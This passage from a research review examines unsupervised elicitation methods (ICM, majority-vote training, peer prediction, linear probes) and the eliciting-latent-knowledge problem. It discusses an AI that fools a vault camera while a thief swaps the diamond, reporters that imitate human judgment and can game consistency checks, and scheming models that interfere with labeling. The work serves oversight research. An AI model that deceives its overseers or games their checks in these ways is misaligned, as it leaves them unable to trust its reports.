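Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, the typical sizes are equal and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what the team measured on problems with a correct majority. If the errors have no common direction, the update is about 13 degrees off the correct one with a batch of 256 problems and only 4 degrees off with a batch of 2,560, because larger batches average out unrelated errors. If the errors agree with each other as much as the correct updates do, the angles are 19 and 17 degrees, because larger batches don't average out shared errors.

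Wilson and colleagues compared the majority-vote update with the correct one in five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for the limited number of problems, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the main model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3, the errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct updates.

They also introduced errors on purpose. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random didn't change the direction of the update. They then reversed the same share by a single rule, penalizing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when the directions match, fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% of the rewards by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

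In the toy model, too, eight unrelated errors did less harm than four that followed the exclamation mark. This suggests that when a model trains on ICM's labels, scattered mistakes matter much less than mistakes that all follow a salient feature.

Rahman and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the correct answer with the model's own most common mistake in a fixed share of the training problems. Qwen models still improved on math and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models did worse when at least 50% were wrong. On math, the Llama model earned nearly the same training reward regardless of how many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them. Unrelated errors can also do harm, then, if a model easily memorizes individual answers.

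Wilson and colleagues also trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 20 steps on majority votes. Afterward, its majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong before, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would produce. The model did not train on any of the 66, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. Over all 500 test problems, it raised the accuracy of majority answers from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. So updates that point in nearly the same direction at each step can lead to quite different models.

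This account is consistent with the collapses because it covers a much shorter period. The measured runs lasted 20 steps, while most of the collapses came after hundreds. Even within 20 steps, there were signs of trouble. Errors from different steps had a small component in common, so they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The model's uncertainty about its next words also rose sharply after step 15.

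The comparison of directions also leaves out problems on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because scoring against the correct answers gives no update there. These made up 92 of the 256 problems in the main model's first batch. When every solution is wrong, the majority answer is wrong too, and voting can still push the model toward it. The comparison may therefore overstate agreement on datasets with many problems the model can't solve.

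The studies also differ on whether a model should keep updating its votes. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as current votes but provided far less of the correct update. Both findings can be true if fixed labels make training slower but more stable.

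Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when many problems share the same error, such as a widespread misconception, or when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate.

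## Safeguards and which failures each one removes

Researchers designed most safeguards against degenerate labelings to prevent constant ones, which are easy to define and detect. Errors that share a pattern are harder to prevent, because labels that follow the wrong feature can satisfy every rule and have plausible proportions. The 20-item toy model helps show which labelings each safeguard would remove. Experiments have tested only some of the safeguards, often with methods other than ICM.

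### Logical consistency rules

As the toy model showed, consistency rules can exclude constant labelings but can still allow inverted labels and labels that follow a feature found in exactly one claim of each pair. A rule that only requires each math problem to have at most one correct answer also allows every answer to be labeled False.

The rules only work on items that can contradict each other. If a dataset has none, a user can add the opposite of every claim. This doubles the dataset and makes ICM take about four times as long, because its computation grows with the square of the number of items. Wen and colleagues kept their rules simple because finer logical relations between items are hard to determine.

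A rule can also leak the correct answers, as happened with TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues say they used the same rule for it as for math. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, two answers to a question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched and different labels if they didn't.

This rule reduces the possible labelings of six answers to a question from 64 to two, one entirely right and one entirely wrong. Suppose the model judges single answers correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of its judgments then gives the right labeling 84% of the time for a question with five answers and 90% of the time for one with nine, even though its individual judgments are no more accurate.

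Even a legitimate rule can make a benchmark too easy. In the GSM8K test set, every problem has one right and one wrong solution, so a method that is allowed to compare them only has to score the right one higher. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model that is 70% accurate on single solutions picks the right one of two 77% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues left the gain from comparing out of their main results because a user with only one answer to check would have nothing to compare it with.

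One way to check a rule for leakage is to ask whether somebody who doesn't know the answers could have written it. The rule that two different numbers can't both be the answer to a sum passes this check, but a rule that two differently worded answers to a trivia question are both false fails, because writing it requires the golden labels.

### Class-balance penalties

A user who knows roughly how common each label should be can penalize other proportions. Arazo and colleagues did this for image classifiers with the term

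$$R_A=\sum_{c} p_c\log\frac{p_c}{\bar h_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the assumed share of class $c$ and $\bar h_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to that class. The penalty is zero when the two match for every class, and it grows without limit as the average for any expected class approaches zero. They included it because early in training, when most predictions are wrong, a network tends to reduce its loss by predicting the same class for everything.

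Arazo and colleagues focused on balanced data, so they assumed that all classes are equally common. With two classes, a model whose average probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 gets a penalty of 1.61. If 99% of the items really do belong to one class, correct predictions also get this penalty, while a model that splits the items evenly gets none.

Assuming the right proportions may not help either. Suppose the user correctly assumes that 99% of command sequences are safe. A model that gives every sequence a 99% chance of being safe has the right average, so the penalty is zero, even though its predictions don't distinguish between any two sequences. Arazo and colleagues also penalize uncertain predictions by adding their average entropy to the loss. But a 99% prediction has an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a 50% prediction, so this term barely penalizes it.

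Small batches make the penalty less accurate. If 1% of sequences are malicious, about 37% of random batches of 100 contain none, and in those batches the penalty pushes the model to label some sequences malicious anyway.

Some methods force a balance between True and False labels without using a formula. In one version of bootstrapping, Shrivastava and colleagues took the model's predictions for 512 items and kept the 64 most confident True labels and the 64 most confident False ones as examples. If only 1% of the items were malicious, the 512 would include about five malicious items, so at least 59 of the 64 examples labeled malicious would be wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* suggests resampling the data using rough labels, for example from the model's predictions without examples. It warns that salient features and unanswerable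 questions could make those labels wrong as well.

In the toy model, a balance penalty would remove the all-True labeling but not the exclamation-mark or inverted labelings, which each have ten True and ten False labels.

### Paying people for agreement

Organizations that pay people to label data have a similar problem when they can't check the answers. The simplest solution is to pay two raters whenever they give the same item the same label. But if all raters label everything "good", they always agree and get full payment without looking at the items. No rater can earn more by changing only their own labels, so this is an equilibrium, much like a fixed point in ICM.

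Methods for getting honest reports in this situation are called peer prediction. The original version, from 2005, required advance knowledge of how raters' observations are correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid this requirement by either getting the information from the raters or having each rater label several similar items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used several items to subtract the agreement that would happen by chance. A rater's expected reward is

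$$\Pr(\text{agreement on the same item})-\Pr(\text{agreement on two different items})$$

Raters who always report "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who flip coins also earn zero on average. If honest raters are correct with probability $p$ and a share $q$ of the items are good, their expected reward per item is

$$2(2p-1)^2\,q(1-q)$$

(The paper leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) With 90% accuracy, the average reward is 0.32 when half the items are good, but only 0.013 when 99% are. Chance variation easily hides a reward that small. By a rough calculation, the average reward is two standard errors above zero after about 16 items in the balanced case and about 7,500 in the unbalanced one. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that payments can be scaled up if the imbalance has a known limit. Larger payments compensate raters for their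 effort, but the noise grows too.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues gave a simpler proof that with two labels, honest reporting pays more than any other strategy except swapping the labels, which pays the same. They thought swapping was unlikely among human raters, who would have to coordinate for no extra money. In ICM, a single model predicts all the labels, so coordination is easy. Only the meanings it has learned for True and False make the swap less likely.

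With more than two labels, a partly degenerate strategy can score higher than honest reporting. When essay graders use a scale from one to five, a one from one grader often makes a two from another more likely. The graders then score higher if they all report a one whenever they think the grade is a one or a two. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Their solution also counts different grades as agreement if they tend to occur together. No strategy then scores higher than honest reporting, and grading without looking at the essay scores strictly lower. But the organizer has to know which grades tend to occur together or estimate this from many reports.

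None of these corrections help if raters coordinate on something other than the truth, a problem Shnayder and colleagues also mention. Graders who all judge essays by length will agree far more on the same essay than on two different ones, so their agreement looks genuine.

### Subtracting label frequencies from a model's score

Machine learning researchers use a similar correction based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, applied it to sorting words into grammatical classes without labeled examples. One classifier sees the word and another sees only the words around it, and training rewards them for choosing the same class. They could agree perfectly by always choosing class 1, so Stratos maximized

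$$J=H(Z)-H(q,p)$$

The cross-entropy $H(q,p)$ measures how badly the context classifier predicts the word classifier's choices. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the classes over the whole dataset, which is highest when all classes are equally common. If every word gets the same class, both terms are zero. If the classifiers agree perfectly on 45 equally common classes, $J$ is about 5.5 bits.

On news text with 45 classes, this method reached an accuracy of 78.1%. To measure accuracy, Stratos had to match each discovered class to its most frequent true class, because the objective doesn't determine which class is nouns and which is verbs. Small batches can also cause problems, because the entropy depends on the whole dataset and a small batch gives a biased estimate of it. Stratos could optimize $J$ with batches of 80 examples, but a closely related objective failed unless batches were as large as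 10,000.

*Information Theoretic Co-Training* (McAllester, 2018) proposed the objective and tried it on recorded speech. One network labeled a short stretch of sound with one of 64 symbols, and another tried to predict that symbol from the sound just before it. The entropy term didn't fully prevent collapse, since the first network stopped using all but 21 symbols within the first few passes through the data.

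The networks could also have agreed by using the symbols to identify the speaker. McAllester prevented this by calculating the entropy separately for each recording. A speaker's identity doesn't change within a recording, so symbols that only identify the speaker have zero entropy there and don't improve the training objective.

For ICM, a similar correction would subtract the log frequency of each label:

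$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\sum_i\log f(y_i)$$

Here $f(y)$ is the share of items labeled $y$. This adds about 13.9 points to the score of a 20-item labeling if half the labels are True, and nothing if all of them are.

Subtracting the log probability that the model gives each label without any examples might seem just as good. In their deception experiment, Qiu and colleagues similarly subtracted each solution's own log probability. The table shows both corrections in the toy model.

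| Labeling | Mutual predictability | After subtracting log frequencies | After subtracting log probabilities without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −4.5 | +9.4 | +0.1 |
| Inverted truth | −4.5 | +9.4 | +27.4 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.0 | +12.8 | +16.9 |
| All True | −0.7 | −0.7 | +17.5 |

Subtracting label frequencies moves the all-True labeling from first place to last. The exclamation-mark labeling then scores highest, and the correct labeling still ties with the one that flips every label.

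Subtracting the log-probabilities that labels get without examples makes the result much worse, because the labeling with the most errors wins. Without examples, the toy predictor gives correct labels a probability of about 0.8 and wrong ones about 0.2, so the subtraction adds about 0.2 to the score for each correct label and 1.6 for each wrong one. If the predictor gave every label 0.5 instead, the correction would add the same 13.9 points to every labeling, and the all-True labeling would still score highest. The correction doesn't penalize constant labels in either case, because these probabilities don't depend on the other labels. Using it to compare a few given solutions, as Qiu and colleagues did, is safer than searching for the labels with the highest score.

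Subtracting frequencies also stops working when one label is rare. Suppose the correct label is True for 99 of 100 items, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.80 in the correct labeling and 0.99 in the all-True labeling. The correct labeling scores −22.3, and the correction adds only 5.6, bringing it to −16.7. The all-True labeling wins with a score of −1.0. The correct labeling would win only if its labels had an average probability above about 0.94.

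McAllester's approach suggests a way to remove the influence of a salient feature that the user can name. If the user calculates label frequencies separately for items with and without an exclamation mark, the exclamation-mark labeling is constant within each group and its score falls to −1.0. The correct labeling still scores +9.4, because half the items in each group are true. But if the feature is related to truth, the correction also lowers the correct labeling's score.

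### Stopping early, restarting and anchoring

Stopping a search at its most accurate point would avoid a later decline, but the user needs correct labels to find that point. Qiu and colleagues also recommend limiting how strongly the search favors likely answers, but choosing the best limit requires correct labels too.

A user without correct labels can still watch the share of True labels and stop when it approaches zero or 100%. This catches a collapse into constant labels but not a drift toward the wrong feature.

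Restarting the search from different random labels doesn't need correct labels either. Keeping the highest-scoring result fixes only search failures. But if several runs with similar scores end at very different labelings, the user also learns that the score doesn't single out one answer. Repeating runs is slow with ICM, since a single run on 256 items took Shrivastava and colleagues hours. On the same dataset, their bootstrapping method labeled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

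Anchoring keeps the search close to the original model's predictions. Qiu and colleagues, for example, drew half of their new answers from the original prompt. In the toy model, giving the original and current predictions equal weight wouldn't be enough to escape a wrong labeling if the search always picks the most likely label. When every item is labeled True, a false item has a 0.94 probability of the label True given the other labels and about 0.20 without examples. The average is 0.57, so the label stays True. The original predictions would need a weight of about 60% to change it. If the search samples labels according to their probabilities, as Qiu and colleagues' version does, it picks False for that item 43% of the time and can soon leave the all-True labeling.

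Anchoring also works only if the original predictions are good. Without examples, the base models that Wen and colleagues tested scored at about chance on GSM8K and Alpaca, so anchoring to those predictions would have added mostly noise. The strength of the anchor is also hard to choose without labels. Mixup and a minimum number of true labels per batch reduced confirmation bias in image classifiers, but both apply during training, and the second requires true labels.

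### Trusted labels

Correct labels for even a few items can rule out labelings that unsupervised scores can't, but the number needed depends on how the method uses them. Suppose the toy search has stopped at the exclamation-mark labeling, and the user corrects some of the wrong labels and keeps them fixed. With 20 items, three corrections are enough for the predictor to favor truth on the rest. With 2,000 items, it takes about 400, because the predictor also uses the remaining labels as evidence, and most of them still fit the exclamation mark.

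The user could instead keep the trusted labels out of the search and use them to choose between finished labelings. Ten random items are usually enough, even for a very large dataset, because a labeling that is right half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all ten. This check also exposes inverted labels. It only helps if one of the runs has found a good labeling.

Rare classes require more labels. If 1% of command sequences are malicious, a user has to check about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack.

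In peer prediction, even a small chance of being compared with a trusted rater can change everyone's behavior. If all other raters always report "good", a rater earns nothing whatever they do. But if the rater they are compared with might be a trusted one, honest reports earn a little on average, so always reporting "good" is no longer an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is then essentially the only equilibrium, even if the organizer doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

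Their model assumes that raters have only the truth to coordinate on. If nearly everyone grades essays by length, a rater still earns more by doing the same than by being honest, because a comparison with a trusted rater is so unlikely. The same applies if nearly everyone swaps the labels. A few trusted labels may therefore remove the incentive to give constant labels but not the incentive to follow a shared feature.

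### Ensembles and mixed methods

Even when nobody can label the items in question, a user may have correct labels for easier ones. In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reported tests of several ways to improve linear probes. Some of these methods used correct labels for simple number comparisons.

A consensus-weighted ensemble uses no labels. It combines 128 or 256 probes, which point either in random directions or along the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The method adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current ensemble on most of the training items, because otherwise they would cancel out. With this many probes, at least some may respond to truth even if the most salient feature is something else. Averaging can remove errors that differ between probes, but if most of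 the probes respond to the same irrelevant feature, so will the ensemble. The method also doesn't determine which end of the ensemble's scale means True.

The researchers also weighted probes by how well they ranked the easy items. A probe's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{AUROC on the easy items}-0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one that guesses. Finally, they trained single probes on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard items and the ordinary prediction error on the easy ones. The CCS loss should find features that separate the hard claims from their opposites, and the easy labels should exclude features unrelated to truth.

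These methods sometimes helped, but none helped reliably. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided poor results on political statements, and no ensemble or mixed probe reliably separated sexual explicitness from toxicity in online comments.

On the imbalanced command sequences, the larger model did worse with the easy labels and unlabeled data combined (an AUROC of at most 0.75) than with the easy labels alone (0.87).

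Another test combined math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the math solutions and scores near the middle to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ contains the scores of the math solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of math and opinion scores. If both sets have the same average but the math scores have a variance of 4 and the opinion scores 0.25, the result is 94%. If the two sets of scores have identical distributions, it is 50%. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method that worked without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%. Ensembles therefore don't solve the problem of confident labels for questions without an answer. The test is somewhat artificial, since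 the two kinds of item are so different that some methods simply separated one dataset from the other.

The researchers also tried to stop a few probes from dominating an ensemble by scaling every probe's scores to have the same spread. This made the results worse on math problems with a professor's opinion added. The extra computation for probe ensembles is small compared with ICM's, because all the probes can use the same recorded activations.

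### Comparison

The table combines these experiments with the toy model. "Rare label" means that nearly all the items truly have the same label and the user is looking for the exceptions.

| Safeguard | Constant labels, balanced data | Constant labels, rare label | Salient feature | Inverted labels | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency rules | Removed if each group must contain a True claim | Usually remain | Remains unless it breaks a rule | Usually remain | Items that can contradict each other |
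| Class-balance penalty | Removed | False alarms if the assumed shares are equal; near-constant predictions possible if they are right | Remains if it produces the assumed shares | Remain if the classes are equal | The true share of each label |
| Subtracting label frequencies | Removed | Remain unless the model is very confident in the correct labels | Remains unless the user can name it | Remain | A large sample |
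| Early stopping | Avoided if the search finds good labels first | Same | Same | Same | Labels to find the stopping point |
| Restarts, keeping the highest score | Removed only if the correct labels score highest | Same | Same | Same | More computation |
| Anchoring to the original model | Less stable | Less stable if the model recognizes the rare items | Less stable | Less stable | Good original predictions, and labels to set the strength |
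| Trusted labels for some of the items | Removed if a run found better labels | Removed if the sample includes the rare label | Removed if the sample includes items where it conflicts with truth | Removed | Reliable labels for the task itself |
| Consensus-weighted ensemble | Removed by subtracting average activations | Weak results | Mixed results | Remain | Labels to choose the direction |
| Ensemble weighted by easy data | Removed by subtracting average activations | Weak results | Mixed results | Removed if the easy labels generalize | Reliable labels for easier items |
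| Probe trained on both losses | Removed by subtracting average activations | Weak results | Remained in the tests on statements and comments | Removed if the easy labels generalize | Reliable labels for easier items |

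## Eliciting latent knowledge when people hold wrong beliefs

People can find claims where the exclamation mark and the truth disagree, so trusted labels can expose a labeling based on exclamation marks. If a labeling instead gives every claim the label people would give it, trusted labels can't expose its errors, because people make the same errors. Researchers call this problem, which predates ICM, eliciting latent knowledge. It means getting a model to report information it has when its overseers can't check the answer.

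### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. Both videos appear to show the diamond, but to predict the second one correctly, the system probably had to work out that the real diamond would be gone.

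The obvious remedy is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also reports the predictor's state accurately in harder ones. Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

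If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. Correcting the labels only partly solves this. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the scenes correctly. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 flaws gets every label right, but still misses an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

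Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer, so a poorly informed model can be honest but wrong. Their theorems concern models that earn the highest possible reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn their pattern, every such model will reproduce the evaluator's judgments instead of giving its own. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a method that has no preference among equally capable models may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

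The second theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals. It also concerns training on feedback, which ICM doesn't use. But a user who chooses between finished labelings by their accuracy on trusted items faces the same ambiguity.

### Why popular belief is the hardest rival

ICM uses no human labels, but its base model learned from what people write, so it could plausibly label claims by whether people commonly believe them rather than by whether they are true.

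Labels that match popular belief satisfy the consistency rules almost as well as true labels do. People who accept a claim usually reject its opposite, and they rarely accept two different answers to the same sum. These labels also have about the right proportions of True and False, since people are right about most ordinary claims.

A base model also learns popular beliefs thoroughly, and the wording of ICM's prompts may make it more likely to repeat them. Each item ends with "I think this Claim is", and in ordinary text the next word gives the writer's opinion. If most writers share a misconception, the correct prediction is to repeat it.

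Finally, popular belief agrees with the truth wherever people can check. Someone who suspects that a model is following exclamation marks can collect counterexamples, but nobody can knowingly collect errors that everyone currently shares. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think it knows.

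### An example with 100 claims

Suppose a dataset has 100 claims and people are right about 95 of them, so the true and popular labelings differ on five. As in the earlier toy model, a predictor infers which rule the labels follow, starting with even odds between truth and popular belief. A label follows the truth rule with probability 0.90 and the popular rule with probability 0.92, because common opinion is slightly easier to predict.

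Both labelings are fixed points. The true labeling has a mutual predictability of 100 × ln 0.90, or about −10.5, and the popular one has 100 × ln 0.92, or about −8.3, so the popular one scores higher. The ranking would reverse if the true labels were easier to predict than the popular ones.

Now suppose the search leaves the five disputed claims until last. The other 95 labels fit both rules, but they fit the popular rule slightly better, which shifts the odds in its favor:

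$$\left(\frac{0.92}{0.90}\right)^{95}\approx 8$$

At 8 to 1, the predictor gives the popular answer to the first disputed claim a probability of 0.83. Once that claim has the popular label, the other four become even more likely to get their popular labels.

A trusted set containing the 95 undisputed claims can rule out constant labels, inverted labels and labels that follow punctuation. It can't distinguish the two remaining labelings, because both get all 95 right. Keeping the trusted labels fixed during the search doesn't help either, because the odds still favor popular belief 8 to 1.

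The perfect score is also misleading, because the 95 claims aren't a random sample. If they were, the user could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 3%. The other five claims are missing because people can't check them. These are the only claims for which anyone needed the model, and the popular labeling gets all five wrong.

Random sampling doesn't solve this unless someone can correctly label every claim in the sample. A random sample of 45 claims has about a 95% chance of including a disputed one, but people would label it wrongly and count the right answer as an error. If people labeled all 100 claims, the popular labeling would score 100% and the true labeling 95%.

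### Whether the safeguards help

Suppose 50 of the 100 claims are true, and people wrongly accept three false claims and reject two true ones. The popular labeling then has 51 True labels. The table shows how each safeguard would affect the choice between the two labelings.

| Safeguard | Does it separate truth from popular belief? |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency rules | Only if some popular beliefs contradict each other |
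| Class-balance penalty | No, because 50 and 51 True labels get almost the same penalty |
| Subtracting label frequencies | No, because it changes the gap between the scores by only 0.02 points |
| Early stopping | No, because the user has no correct labels for the disputed claims |
| Restarts, keeping the highest score | No, but if runs disagree, the user may learn which claims are in dispute |
| Anchoring to the original model | Probably not, because the original predictions also reflect what people write |
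| Trusted labels | Only if they include correct labels for disputed claims |
| Consensus-weighted ensemble | No, because probes for truth and for belief agree on 95% of the claims |
| Methods that use easy labels | Not through the easy labels, because truth and belief agree on easy claims |

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for differences in how the two reporters work. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, so penalizing complexity might favor the translator. But the dictionary, unlike the model of human reasoning, grows as the predictor's concepts become stranger.

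They were more hopeful about penalizing computation, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The training questions would have to be hard enough for this reuse to save enough computation to matter.

Another idea is to compare answers across scenes. If the same tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is visible in only one, a human simulator reports it only in that one, and the inconsistency looks suspicious. A more sophisticated reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

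The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later offered prizes for solutions. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose among stories that a person would find plausible.

ICM can't use safeguards of this kind without modification, because it looks only at the probabilities a model gives to True and False.

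### Reasons the truth might still win

A false belief has to fit with everything else the model has learned. For example, the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains fits poorly with the fact that damage to many different parts of the brain causes serious problems. Adding related claims that people can check might therefore make a popular error harder to predict. There is some evidence for this from Qiu and colleagues, who found that honest math solutions predicted each other better than deceptive ones did. But GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions for the experiment, whereas people have often had years to develop arguments for popular errors.

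A strong model may also detect contradictions that people have missed. In the physics test described at the start, GPT-6 Astra's answers led physicists to find errors in their own reference solutions, so its knowledge wasn't limited to what those experts believed. But it had to work through long calculations, whereas ICM requires an immediate True or False. The methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* also had the model answer without reasoning first. Reasoning might help most on claims where popular belief is wrong.

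Trusted labels could include questions that people once got wrong. In the example, the odds start at 8 to 1 for popular belief. Adding one correctly labeled disputed claim to the 95 others makes them about 1.4 to 1 for truth, and adding two makes them about 16 to 1 for truth. But people have since corrected the old errors, and the corrections are in the model's training text, so the labels also fit a rule of following what well-informed people believe today, just as the vault operator's labels fit a better-informed human simulator. A model trained only on text from before the corrections would be a fairer test, but it might not know the right answers.

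### Tests with models that give wrong answers

TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions, but it is a weak test of whether a method can elicit what a model knows when people are wrong. ICM's consistency rule leaked answers on it. People have also refuted these misconceptions in writing, so a model can do well by following informed writers. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simpler methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

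A more direct test needs a model that has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition was to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high, so 25 + 31 = 66 counted as true.

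The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using prompts with Bob. The best probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct answers with Alice's prompts reached 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. This result is encouraging for the use of trusted labels, because the best probe's training labels covered only easy questions on which the model was truthful.

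Unsupervised probes did worse, particularly when their training data included the hard questions. This matters because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can use hard questions without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. For the PCA-based probe, the figure fell from 54% to 36%.

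Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on Alice's easy questions to recognize when a model was working in an unusual way. Using the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector could warn a user that an answer is unreliable without providing the right one.

These models differ from a base model that has learned a popular misconception. Fine-tuning taught them both the correct and the wrong answers, and a name in the prompt indicated which to give. Most of the errors followed simple rules. A base model learns a real misconception from the same training text as the truth, with no marker to distinguish them, and may represent the two in much the same way.

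Later experiments with trusted easy labels had mixed results. For example, the probe trained on number comparisons worked fairly well on computer commands only with the larger model. In the comments on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, someone who appears to be on the team warned that training on easy data doesn't work very well when the hard data are different enough.

### Confident answers to questions that have none

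Some questions have no correct answer for a model to know, yet people hold strong opinions about them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested the methods on a mix of math solutions and political opinions. Each opinion answered a question such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the opinions to leave only value judgments. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the math.

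The methods' relative confidence was below 60%, but this measure doesn't isolate overconfidence, because it also falls when the average scores differ. If $G$ contains the math scores and $P$ the opinion scores, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the variance of their equal mixture $X$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2$$

If the averages are equal, a result of 60% means that the opinion scores are spread about 82% as widely as the math scores. But the result would also be 60% if every opinion got the same score, about 1.15 standard deviations from the math average. Both problems occurred, the first with bootstrapped prompting, which ranked the math solutions well but was overconfident on the opinions, and the second with Contrast-Consistent Search, which mostly separated the math from the political opinions.

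A supervised probe did much better when the researchers gave it correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for the opinions. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

ICM was not part of this test, but it has to label every item True or False. On a question of values, its label may just reflect a common opinion, in which case high confidence would not be evidence that the model knows something people don't.

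### Failures that nobody notices

In the example with 100 claims, the popular labeling would pass every check available to the user. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* gives the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Without correct labels for those cases, users might not discover that the method had failed until the failure had catastrophic consequences.

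Ordinary benchmarks can't rule this out, because their golden labels also come from people. If everyone shares an error, the benchmark counts the right answer as wrong, and a method that elicits the truth scores lower than one that repeats the error.

Researchers can partly avoid this with sandwiching, in which the people supervising a model know less than the experts who later check its answers. In a version of this approach, Mallen and colleagues used correct answers to the hard questions to test their probes but not to train them. But the experts in such tests already know the correct answers, so those answers may also be in the model's training text.

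A reader of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that solved most of the latest benchmark. Under the higher standard set in the reply, a method should solve about 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use. Passing would be much better evidence than high accuracy on GSM8K, but it wouldn't show how the method behaves on errors nobody has identified.

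### Models that interfere on purpose

The wrong labels discussed so far come from what the model learned. A scheming model, which pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers, might deliberately interfere with the labeling. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* explicitly leaves this problem aside, and none of the safeguards in the table address it.

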